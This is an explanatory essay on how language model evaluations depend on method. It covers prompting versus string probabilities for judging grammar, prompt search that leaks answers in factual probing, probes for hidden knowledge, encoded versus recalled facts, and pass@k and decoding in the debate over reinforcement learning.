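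Hu and colleagues also repeated the original test using the same instructions the human participants had received, which were to answer C if the sentence was correct and N if it was not. The models could originally answer in their own words. With the new instructions, the bias toward "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci2. Davinci2 and davinci3 still scored near chance, but two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, did better than the human participants.

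The original researchers, Leivada, Günther and Dentella, pointed out in *Reply to Hu et al* (2024) that fewer than half of the sentences in the new test came from their own material. They also found one lenient scoring decision, in which the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" had counted as a C. Their main objection was that the pairs replaced a judgment about one sentence with a comparison between two. If probability reveals grammar, they argued, a cut-off should separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. They found that even the cut-off that classified the most sentences correctly did little better than guessing.

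| Percent correct | davinci2 | davinci3 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about single sentences | 59 | 56 |
| Probabilities of single sentences, best cut-off | 60 | 58 |
| Probabilities compared within pairs | near 100, except center embedding | near 100, except center embedding |

Hu and colleagues had switched from questions to probabilities and from single sentences to pairs at the same time. The middle row separates these two changes. For these two models, reading the probabilities made hardly any difference unless the sentences were also in pairs.

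### One pair, measured both ways

The effect of pairing is easiest to see in an example. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, the 2023 paper by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy that began this line of argument, uses the pair "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The probabilities below are invented for illustration. A model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for the words, each given the words before it:

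P(Every child has studied) = 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.002 = 2 × 10⁻⁹

P(Every child have studied) = 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.0005 × 0.002 = 2 × 10⁻¹¹

Only the third factor differs. The grammatical sentence is 100 times as probable as its partner, so the model passes.

Now suppose we ask the same model whether each sentence is good English. After the question about "has", it assigns 0.7 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no". After the question about "have", it assigns 0.55 to "yes" and 0.35 to "no". If we take the more probable answer, it is "yes" both times, so the model scores 50 percent and seems biased toward "yes", like the models in the original experiment. But "yes" is less probable for the faulty sentence, so comparing the probabilities of "yes" for the two sentences would also reveal the distinction.

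A probability cut-off can wrongly reject grammatical sentences about unusual subjects. A model might give "Every archivist has sneezed" a probability of 10⁻¹³, far below that of the ungrammatical "Every child have studied", because people seldom write about archivists sneezing.

### What makes a demand auxiliary

Hu and Levy argued that asking a model about a sentence tests both its knowledge of the language and its ability to report on that knowledge, which they call metalinguistic judgment. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, connect this to an old problem in the study of children. Infants of six to nine months will look toward an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required them to speak would miss what they understand.

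Psychologists call such obstacles task demands, and a demand is auxiliary if it has nothing to do with the ability under test. Hu and Frank note that a test with fewer auxiliary demands measures the ability more directly but isn't necessarily easier. For example, using larger numbers makes an arithmetic test harder without adding an auxiliary demand, while turning the sum into a word problem adds one. They compared tests with high and low demands in reasoning, word prediction and grammar. Models did worse on the high-demand tests, and the gap was widest for smaller models and those with less training.

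A rise in scores after the evaluator removes a demand does not show that the demand was auxiliary. Scores on an arithmetic test also rise when the numbers get smaller, but that doesn't mean large numbers were masking the ability to add them. To avoid Kripke's circularity, the evaluator has to argue that the demand is auxiliary based on what the ability is. That argument could succeed even if removing the demand didn't change the score.

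In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025), Hu, Wilcox and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could know the structure of English as well as any other model and still be unable to answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical. Children likewise speak grammatically for years before they learn what grammar is.

It is harder to show that judging a single sentence is auxiliary. Leivada and her colleagues think a model that needs a comparison already differs from people, who can tell that "Every child have studied" is wrong without seeing the alternative. On the traditional view, a grammar determines which sentences belong to the language. Sorting single sentences into good and bad is therefore close to what many linguists mean by knowing a grammar, and an evaluator who drops that requirement may be changing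 the ability under test.

### Probability as evidence of grammar

An older objection to using probabilities at all is that a sentence can be grammatical but unlikely, like Chomsky's 1957 example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that the distinction between what is likely and what is grammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models. They learn to predict text, and unlikely sentences and ungrammatical ones are both rare in text.

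Hu, Wilcox and colleagues accept that the two notions differ, and work out when one can still be evidence of the other. Suppose a writer has a message *m* to express. Usually the writer finds the grammatical wording, which they assume to be unique, but with a small probability ε the writer makes an error. The probability of a grammatical sentence is then roughly the probability of its message. Its ungrammatical partner requires the same message and an error as well:

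log P(grammatical) ≈ log P(*m*)

log P(ungrammatical) ≈ log P(*m*) + log ε + log A

The term A allows for the number of different errors the writer could have made, and for other messages that could have produced the same faulty sentence through a single error. It has to be about the same for every pair. Subtracting the second line from the first removes the message:

log P(grammatical) − log P(ungrammatical) ≈ −log(ε × A)

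In the invented example, the ratio of 100 to 1 means that ε × A is 0.01. This product depends on the error, not on how often people write about children studying.

If two sentences express different messages, P(*m*) does not cancel, and it can easily outweigh the effect of a grammatical error. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, assigned a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", as one would expect of a model trained mostly on text about a single moon. By this argument, a cut-off should work badly even for a model sensitive to grammar.

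Hu and colleagues tested this and two related predictions on 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. When they pooled the English sentences, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75 percent of the time, even with several corrections for length and word frequency. Within pairs, the models assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability about 80 percent of the time. Pairs that people judged further apart in acceptability also tended to differ more in probability.

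So the failed cut-off is weak evidence that davinci2 and davinci3 lacked grammatical knowledge. A model with no such knowledge would also fail, however, so evidence that they had it must come from the pairs. The pairs provide that evidence only if the model predicts text reasonably well and the two sentences in each pair mean nearly the same thing.

Part of Katzir's objection still holds. According to the derivation, the pairs measure how rarely writers make a given error. Many people write "between you and I", so a good predictor of text should give it a fairly high probability, even if a grammarian would call it wrong. A model could do well on most pairs by learning which errors are rare, without distinguishing errors from text that is rare for other reasons.

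*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports some evidence that models do separate them. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognize grammatical sentences from a model's internal states. The probe did better than the model's probabilities on both pairs and single sentences, and a probe trained on English also worked for other languages. This weakens the claim that models can only compare sentences. However, the probe learned from labeled examples, so the measurement relied on people's judgments of grammaticality.

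Minimal pairs also depend on such labels, though less obviously. A model almost always assigns a higher probability to one of two sentences, even if both are fine. It will do so for "Sam gave the children presents" and "Sam gave presents to the children", and nobody would conclude that one of them is ungrammatical by the model's standards. The difference in probability is evidence about grammar only if exactly one of the sentences contains an error, and the 2025 paper includes this condition in its definition of a minimal pair.

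This is not a problem if the claim is that a model can tell good English from bad, because English speakers set the standard. But defining competence purely by probabilities would require string probability to define the model's own grammar. It cannot, because without the linguist's labels the probabilities do not determine which sentences that grammar forbids.

### When the two methods disagree

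If a model's prompted answers reflected its probabilities, even in garbled form, it would be natural to treat the probabilities as its knowledge and the answers as an imperfect expression of that knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested whether the answers do reflect the probabilities in 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The study used 1,048 minimal pairs and eight ways of asking.

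Both methods gave high accuracy, so the models could evidently handle the questions. But the two methods tended to get different pairs wrong. Their agreement was about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A low score might only mean that the reports are noisy, so Song and colleagues also compared models that differed only in the random numbers from which their training started. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should predict them better than they predict the probabilities of a model that differs only in this way. They found no such advantage, either for grammar or in a second experiment on predicting the next word. They conclude that prompted knowledge of grammar is real but distinct from the knowledge a model uses to assign probabilities.

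Song and colleagues treat a model's probabilities, rather than its answers to prompts, as the ground truth about its competence. This is hard to justify by their accuracy scores, which were higher for probabilities in models with fewer than 70 billion parameters but higher for prompting in larger models. If competence were defined by the best score, it would move from the probabilities to the answers as models grow.

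A better justification for using probabilities is that training directly teaches a model to assign them to text. This justification doesn't depend on which answers are right. But linguists usually do the reverse with people, trusting their considered judgments more than their everyday speech, which is full of slips. Dentella and colleagues can reasonably ask why a model's considered judgments should count for less than the probabilities it assigns.

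After training a model on text, developers post-train it to follow instructions and answer questions, which can change the probabilities it assigns. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, compared models before and after post-training on 121,305 minimal pairs in 101 languages. All the pairs tested agreement, mostly between subjects and verbs.

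In Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, post-training lowered the accuracy of the probabilities from 86 to 76 percent. Accuracy on direct questions fell only from 84 to 82 percent, so asking became the more accurate method. In the post-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the probabilities were more accurate than the answers, at 79 percent compared with 57. Chen and Jumelet scored post-trained models in their chat format and the original models on plain text, so some of the change may come from the format.

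They also found that accuracy measured from probabilities depends on the text placed before the sentences. Before scoring a pair in German, for example, they could add a line in German stating that a German sentence follows. Such cues raised the average accuracy of the largest original models from 82 to 84 percent, with the greatest gains in languages with little text on the web. One could defend the cue, whether or not it improved accuracy, as removing an auxiliary demand, since working out which language a short sentence belongs to is different from knowing its grammar.

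Probabilities can also have auxiliary demands. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026), which tests how meaning depends on emphasis, found that only sufficiently large models could handle the questions. For those models, however, asking could be more reliable than reading probabilities when a sentence's style differed from the model's usual writing, because an unusual style lowers a sentence's probability without making it less grammatical.

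### Equal conditions for people and models

An evaluator could compare people and models under the same conditions, instead of looking for the best conditions for a model. Andrew Lampinen did this in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2024). Earlier research had found that people handled sentences with nested clauses more reliably than models did. But the people had received instructions and training, while the models had to answer without any examples. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, still much less than the training people had received, large models did better than the people had. The result did not depend much on the particular structures and words in the examples, which suggests that the examples conveyed the task rather than teaching the grammar.

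Equal treatment is attractive because an evaluator can specify it without consulting the answer key, for instance by deciding to give both groups worked examples. In the original dispute, identical instructions removed most of the bias toward "yes" but left the older models near chance, a mixed result that no one had arranged in advance.

Equal treatment of people and models still has to be equal in some respect, and the choice can matter. Dentella and colleagues dropped 14 people from their study for misjudging simple control sentences such as "Red is new door the". This is a normal way to exclude inattentive participants, but it relies on wrong answers about grammar to identify them. The models faced no such check. Equal treatment could mean keeping the 14 people or dropping any model that failed the same sentences.

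Hu and colleagues (2025) reject identical tests as the standard of fairness, because the same test may burden one group and not the other. They borrow Lampinen's example that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube, and argue that each group should get a test suited to it. That may well be right, but the evaluator then again has to decide which burdens are independent of the ability being tested, and can no longer avoid that decision by giving both groups the same test.

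Testing both sides under identical conditions can also favor one of them by design. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) asked people and models comprehension questions and told both to answer in one word. This instruction doesn't give away any answers, but the researchers chose it because models had scored better with it in earlier work, and they took it to provide "optimal conditions for a fair evaluation".

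A comparison with people can't supply the answer key either when people themselves get the answers wrong. Many readers don't notice that "The cake that the boy who the teacher praised was delicious" lacks a verb to say what the boy did with the cake. Linguists still call such sentences ungrammatical and attribute the mistake to the limits of human memory. They agree less about "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the answer key in the dispute marks as wrong but 43 percent of the participants accepted. The original study attributed such answers to lapses of performance, while Hu and colleagues attribute them to variation among English speakers. A linguist who calls the first kind of answer a slip and the second a difference in usage needs a view about what speakers would say if memory and attention didn't limit them. That view is an analysis of human grammar under ideal conditions, and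 the labels used to grade the models already rely on it.

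## Facts recovered by searching for better prompts

Dante was born in Florence, no matter what people or language models say. Unlike a test of grammar, a test of factual knowledge therefore doesn't need an answer key based on people's judgments. It is harder to tell whether a right answer came from the model or from the prompt, especially if an evaluator tried many prompts and kept the best one.

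### A lower bound on what a model knows

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues tested language models on facts written as sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". Each fact has a subject (Dante), a relation (place of birth) and an object (Florence), and they counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly predicted the missing object. They wrote one template by hand for each relation. The most widely used part of their test, LAMA (Language Model Analysis), has 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each, taken from the public database Wikidata. The best model they tested was BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in missing words.

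"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" (Petroni et al., 2019) tested models with fill-in-the-blank templates and reported that some templates worked better than others. Its scores were therefore presented as only a lower bound on what a model knows. A correct answer was taken to show that the model knows the fact, but a model that answered incorrectly might have succeeded with another wording.

This holds only if every right answer comes from the model's knowledge, and some prompts supply the answer themselves. Any model that can copy will complete "Snowdon is in Europe. Snowdon is in ___". If we counted every fact that some prompt could get out of a model as something it knows, it would know everything anyone could write down. LAMA's templates avoid this problem because each one uses the same words for every subject, and "was born in" mentions no city.

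In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to raise the lower bound on what a language model knows. BERT completed "DirectX is developed by ___" with "Intel", but "___ released the DirectX" with "Microsoft", which is correct. They collected such alternatives from Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a fact, and made others by translating a prompt into German and back. They then scored the candidates on Wikidata facts that were not in the test set.

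Accuracy with the hand-written templates was 31.1 percent. Choosing the best single prompt for each relation raised it to 34.1 percent, and a weighted combination of prompts raised it to 39.6 percent. Some gains were very large. For religion, replacing "x is affiliated with the y religion" with "x who converted to y" added 60 percentage points.

Jiang and colleagues also found that at least one of their prompts recovered the right answer for 52.6 percent of facts. This count is generous because it uses the answer key to pick a prompt separately for each fact. Seven prompts that each always produce the name of a different continent would together score 100 percent on a test about continents. The 39.6 percent figure is safer because it comes from prompts and weights chosen on other facts. That would seem to rule out any help from the answer key, since other people's birthplaces don't reveal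 where John Donne was born.

### What other facts give away

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found that such lists can reveal a good deal about the answers. Suppose a test asks for the genre of ten musicians, of whom six play jazz, two rock, one folk and one soul. With the prompt "X plays ___ music", the model gets two jazz musicians, one rock musician and the folk musician right, and scores 40 percent. With a second prompt, made of odd words, the model outputs "jazz" for every name and scores 60 percent.

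If the musicians used for tuning are similar, the search will choose the second prompt. The evaluator will then report that the model knows at least six of the ten facts, although the model would have given the same answers for ten invented names.

Something very similar happened with AutoPrompt, an automatic search method from 2020. To elicit a musician's genre, it found a prompt consisting of the musician's name followed by "freaking genre orchestra fiction acid ___", and BERT then answered "jazz" more than 95 percent of the time. Accuracy rose from 0.8 percent with the hand-written template to 55.3 percent. But on the 396 genre facts that simple statistical models could not predict from the facts used to tune the prompt, accuracy was 0.3 percent with either prompt. AutoPrompt's designers had tried to prevent this by excluding proper nouns and the correct answers from the prompts.

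A much smaller change can have a similar effect. The search by Jiang and colleagues had changed "has the position of ___" to "has the position of a ___". With the added "a", BERT answered "bishop" for 50.9 percent of the people, up from 9.5 percent. The correct answer was "bishop" for 27.3 percent of them.

Always giving the most common answer for each relation in LAMA scored 22.0 percent, so Jiang and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which calculates accuracy separately for each distinct answer and then averages the results. In the invented test, the prompt that always produces "jazz" scores 100 percent for jazz and zero for the other three genres, an average of 25 percent, while the ordinary prompt averages 46. On LAMA, always giving the most common answer scored only 2.2 percent by this measure. The search still raised BERT's score, but by less than 4 percentage points, from 22.8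 to 26.6.

### Networks that have learned no facts

Zhong and colleagues wanted to know how much a prompt search could gain from the tuning facts alone. They first tested two simple programs without a language model. One always gave the most common answer for each relation and got 17.3 percent of LAMA right. The other also used the words in the subject's name and got 24.6 percent right. It learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

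They then built a network with the same architecture as BERT but with random weights, so it had learned nothing from any text. They tuned prompts for it with their own method, OptiPrompt, which searches over the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network and can settle on lists that match no actual word. The random network answered 19.9 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 50.8 percent for the trained BERT with OptiPrompt.

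The random network had learned no facts, so the fifth it got right must come from the tuning, almost always because the prompt made it give the most common answer. An accuracy score obtained with a tuned prompt is therefore not a lower bound on how many facts the model had learned before the tuning.

To see where the trained model's gains came from, they split LAMA into 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones. A fact was easy if the name-based program could predict it, or if a BERT with some or all of its weights randomized could predict it after fine-tuning on the tuning facts.

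| Prompts (percent correct) | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Best single prompt, including paraphrases | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt beat the hand-written templates by 27 percentage points on the easy facts but only 2 on the hard ones. OptiPrompt beat them by 34 points on the easy facts and 9 on the hard ones. Zhong and colleagues point out that some of the hard facts may follow patterns that the three models missed, but OptiPrompt's 9-point gain is fairly good evidence that a better prompt can recover facts that BERT had learned.

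The control shows that tuning can supply answers, but not how many it supplied to the trained model. Subtracting the random network's 19.9 percent from BERT's 50.8 therefore doesn't measure BERT's knowledge. The result could be too low, because BERT may have learned many of the easy facts. It gave the correct maker of the BMW E9 even with the hand-written template. The result could also be too high, because a trained network may be easier to steer toward a common answer than a random one. AutoPrompt got no right answers from the random network, but in six relations it made the trained BERT give the most common answer more than 95 percent of the time.

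The results for individual relations are more informative. In the test on continents, 72 percent of the places are in Antarctica, and the random network scored 72 percent by always answering "Antarctica". BERT scored 25 percent with the hand-written template and 86 percent with OptiPrompt. Its accuracy on the 270 places outside Antarctica rose from 3 to 51 percent, and answering "Antarctica" more often could not have produced that gain.

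Part of that increase probably comes from a clearer question. When the hand-written template asked where Snowdon "is located", BERT answered "Wales", which is true, but the answer key lists "Europe". A prompt that specifies a continent removes an auxiliary demand. It also makes guessing easier by narrowing the answer to a handful of options.

Knowing other places' capitals is almost no help in guessing a new one, because nearly every place has a different capital. The two simple programs got less than 1 percent right, and the random network got none. The hand-written templates scored 68 percent, higher than the prompts from any of the searches. Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts work well for capitals and that these are hard for the search to find. Still, the result fits their objection, because tuning failed to help in the category where the tuning facts were least useful for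 guessing the answers.

The survey *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023) leaves open whether tuned prompts leak new knowledge into the models. Another possible explanation it considers is that these prompts resemble the models' training text. The remedies it lists include test sets in which every answer is equally common, and a way of correcting a prompt so that it favors no answer before a subject is filled in. Either would stop the "jazz" prompt, but a prompt could still exploit clues in the subjects' names.

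### Ranking answers by internal states

More recent work often looks for knowledge in a model's internal states. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models contain more factual knowledge than their outputs express. They define knowledge relative to a scoring method, which is any procedure that uses the model to give each possible answer a number. For one question, the degree of knowledge is

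K = (pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score) / (all pairs of a right and a plausible wrong answer)

For a whole fact, K is the average over all wordings of the question, though the experiments used only one wording. Under a given scoring method, the model has full knowledge of the fact if K is 1.

External methods use only the probabilities of the model's outputs. Gekhman and colleagues tried the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model labels the answer correct when prompted. Their internal method was a linear probe that read the model's internal state after it had processed the question and the answer. They say that a model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

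One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The example for Google's Gemma 2 9B has two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, "BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model gave "Volvo" a higher probability than three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" a higher probability than none, so K was 3/8. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 5/8, and the probe ranked all eight pairs correctly.

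Across three models and about 1,700 questions, the probe's K was on average 40 percent higher than the best external method's, in relative terms (as 0.7 is to 0.5). The difference was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama 3 8B. On 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

This measurement uses the answer key in several places. Another language model labeled each sampled answer right or wrong by comparing it with the answer in the database. This use is harmless, since every test needs some way to decide which answers are right.

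The researchers also added the database's answer to the list for the 64 percent of questions where the model had not produced it. K therefore measures whether the method can recognize a right answer, even one the model did not produce. Picking the answer with the highest probe score from those the model had produced raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 percent with the right answer added to the list, but adding it requires already knowing it.

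Finally, the probe learned from right and wrong answers to 2,000 other questions, and this step is open to the objection from the LAMA experiments.

### Reading out knowledge or creating it

A classifier trained on enough labeled answers could learn the facts itself, so Gekhman and colleagues took several precautions. They asked only about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, which they considered hard to guess, and removed overlaps between the training and test facts. They trained the classifier mostly on questions the model could already answer, so that it would learn to distinguish right answers from wrong ones rather than familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. The wrong answers came from the model, so they were usually plausible.

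This is convincing for authors and spouses, because knowing who wrote one novel is almost no help in predicting who wrote another. It is less convincing for record labels. In LAMA, the network with random weights got 37.5 percent of them right by always giving the most common one, although LAMA allows only one-word answers, which makes guessing easier. Running the same probe on a model with random weights would help settle the question.

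The comparison is also uneven because the probe was trained on labeled answers and the external methods weren't. Some of the 40 percent could come from that training rather than from access to the model's internal states. A fairer comparison would use a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the model's output.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compared probes with ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, for models that wrote conclusions from given premises. The visible features predicted correctness about as well as the probes did. With more careful labels, they did clearly better in a model with 4 billion parameters, scoring 0.95 against the probe's 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The models tended to fail by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. Wrong names of companies and authors are harder to spot, so the result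 may not carry over to *Inside-Out*. But without the comparison, one could easily have mistaken the probe's success for evidence of hidden knowledge.

Researchers still use probes of this kind to measure knowledge. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trains a probe on correct answers and counts the model as having the knowledge whenever the probe picks the right option. *LUMOS* (2026) uses a similar probe to measure how much a model's internal states retain, regardless of what the model outputs.

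The value of such a measurement depends on its controls, each of which tests a rival explanation. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles the training labels to check that the probe depends on a real connection between labels and internal states. It also trains a classifier on the text alone to show how well the labels can be predicted without the model.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to predict, from a model's internal states, which capabilities a request would require. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B got 60 percent fully right, compared with 36 to 39 percent for classifiers given only the text, so its success can't come only from the surface clues those classifiers use.

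Controls can change how other findings are interpreted. In earlier experiments, models learned from labeled examples to predict the values of their own internal signals, which suggested that they could observe their own states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) repeated this with a signal unrelated to the meaning of the example sentences, obtained from a probe trained on random labels. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the most common label. The models could therefore have done well in the original test by using the meaning of the sentences, without any access to their states.

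Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is there for the probe to find. Tree rings contain information about past rainfall, and a botanist can learn to read it, but we wouldn't say that the tree knows how much it rained in 1850. To credit a model with knowledge, we would also want the information to affect what the model does. Other researchers try to leave correct answers out of the training. Some use methods without labels, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) rewards a model at random.

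### Encoded but not recalled

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, avoid probes and rely on behavior alone, so they could also test models whose internal states are not public. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked 13 models about each fact in several ways, with eight responses per question. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable responses are right. They define two terms:

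- A model **encodes** a fact if it passes **at least one** of two tasks that supply the original context. In one, it continues the Wikipedia text from just before the answer. In the other, it answers a question placed after that text.
- A model **knows** a fact if it passes **all** of four questions without that context. Two ask for the answer in different wordings, and two ask in the reverse direction.

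One fact is that Bobby Paterson played bass in the Scottish band Love and Money. The encoding tasks give the model the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, up to the mention of a bassist, and the model has to supply his name. To count as knowing the fact, it must also name the bassist without the article, and name the band when the question mentions him.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models in the study, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They did not know 26 to 34 percent without a chain of thought, and 11 to 12 percent even with one. Calderon and colleagues conclude that these models have stored nearly all the facts and that their main problem is recall. They suggest that the hidden knowledge found by probes may also consist of facts the models would recall in the right context.

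Here the answer key does not train anything, but it does select. To count as encoded, a fact needs only the better of two results, while to count as known it must survive the worst of four. This difference alone can produce a large gap. Suppose all six questions are equally hard, and a model passes each with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others:

encoded: 1 − 0.1² = 0.99

known: 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

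These numbers are close to the real ones, even though the imaginary model has no special difficulty with recall. Independence is unrealistic, since a model that passes one wording will usually pass the other. But the calculation shows that the size of the gap is weak evidence that a model has trouble recalling facts it has encoded. The difference between rare and popular facts is weak evidence for the same reason. Gemini 3 Pro encodes rare facts almost as often as popular ones (94.5 and 99.5 percent) but recalls a much smaller share of the rare facts it encodes (63.3 and 84.6 percent). An imaginary model with a 0.77 chance of passing each question about a rare fact and a 0.93 chance for a popular one would encode about 95 and 99.5 percent but know only 35 and 75 percent.

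Comparing equal numbers of ordinary and reverse questions avoids this problem. GPT-5 passed both ordinary questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it encoded, and both reverse questions for 74 percent. When given four options to choose from, most models did at least as well on reverse questions as on ordinary ones. This supports the view that they had stored the connection but had trouble producing it in one direction. But this is again a test of recognition, because the right answer was among the options.

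The Wikipedia text might also help a model guess the answer, although it never contains the answer and the researchers chose facts that seemed hard to guess from it. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, received the same passages and failed to encode 85 percent of the facts, so the text alone doesn't make the answers obvious. But a stronger model may be better at guessing from context. Testing a model on passages about events after its training ended would measure how much it can guess, since it could not have stored those facts.

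The effect of thinking is the study's best evidence that storing a fact differs from recalling it. In models trained to think before they answer, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they encoded but did not know directly, and only 5 to 20 percent of the facts they did not encode. The right answers also became more consistent across the eight responses, so Calderon and colleagues reject the explanation that thinking in these models merely produces more varied answers, some of them right by luck.

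The models may have inferred some answers instead of recalling them, and this is harder to rule out. A model that doesn't remember where Oasis first played might reason that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there. Calderon and colleagues consider this less likely because their facts don't require several steps of reasoning. Encoded facts are probably also easier for the model in general. A model needs less help with a fact it missed on one question out of four than with a fact it missed on all four, so thinking would recover more of the encoded facts even if it did nothing special for recall. Comparing encoded and unencoded facts that the model missed on the same number of questions would separate this explanation from a specific effect on recall.

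## Many attempts and the choice of decoding settings

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If Calderon and colleagues had required only one correct response per question instead of a majority, the models would probably have passed more questions. So after choosing a prompt, an evaluator still has to decide how to sample answers from the model and how to count them.

### From probabilities to an answer

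At a temperature of 1, the software draws each next piece of text with the probabilities the model assigns. At any other temperature *T*, it first raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.25, for example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.84 and 0.16. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable piece. Many evaluators also use a top-p cut-off, which keeps only as many of the most probable pieces as are needed to cover, say, 95 percent of the probability.

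With majority voting, the evaluator draws many complete responses and takes the most frequent final answer. This can differ from the greedy answer. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A with a probability of 0.4, which always leads to the answer 12. Otherwise it uses method B, which leads to 15 in 55 percent of cases and to 18 in the rest. If each choice is a single piece of text, the model gives these answers:

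| Percent of responses | 12 | 15 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 40 | 33 | 27 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 16 | 58 | 26 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Majority vote of very many attempts at temperature 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding picks method B because B is the more probable start, so it never reaches 12, the most probable answer overall. If the right answer is 18, both greedy decoding and majority voting get it wrong.

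### One right answer is enough

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. In the example, one attempt at temperature 1 gives 18 with probability 0.27, so pass@10 is 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or about 96 percent.

In practice, nobody knows the true probability. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that researchers still use. The evaluator draws *n* attempts, counts the *c* right ones, and calculates

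pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no right one. With 10 attempts, 2 of them right, and *k* = 3, it is 56/120, so pass@3 is about 0.53. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − p)³ would give 0.49, and estimates of this kind are too low on average.

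"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" tested versions of Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, on 164 problems, each with automatic tests that a correct program must pass. The best version solved 37.7 percent of the problems in one attempt and 77.5 percent in at least one of 100 attempts. It solved 44.5 percent when the program with the highest average log probability per token was chosen from the 100, without running the tests. The paper describes pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts, as the result of letting "an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests" pick the best attempt.

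A programmer who has the tests can act as that oracle. She can run all 100 programs and keep one that passes, so 77.5 percent fairly describes what she and the model can do together. On a mathematics exam, only someone who already has the answers can pick out a correct attempt.

The best temperature also depended on the number of attempts allowed. For one of the smaller models, it was 0.2 for a single attempt but 0.8 for 100, because variety helps when only one attempt has to succeed.

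### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Pass@k is central to a dispute about how models learn to reason. The dispute is over whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches a model to solve new problems or only to solve more reliably those it could already solve. In RLVR, a model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Training usually starts from a base model, which has been trained only to predict text.

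In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the same models after RLVR. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on six benchmarks, ranging from school problems to AIME 2024, a competition for strong high school students. The RLVR-trained models did better at small *k*, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at *k* = 128. They found the same pattern in programming and in problems with images.

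They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it on held-out problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and on MATH500:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

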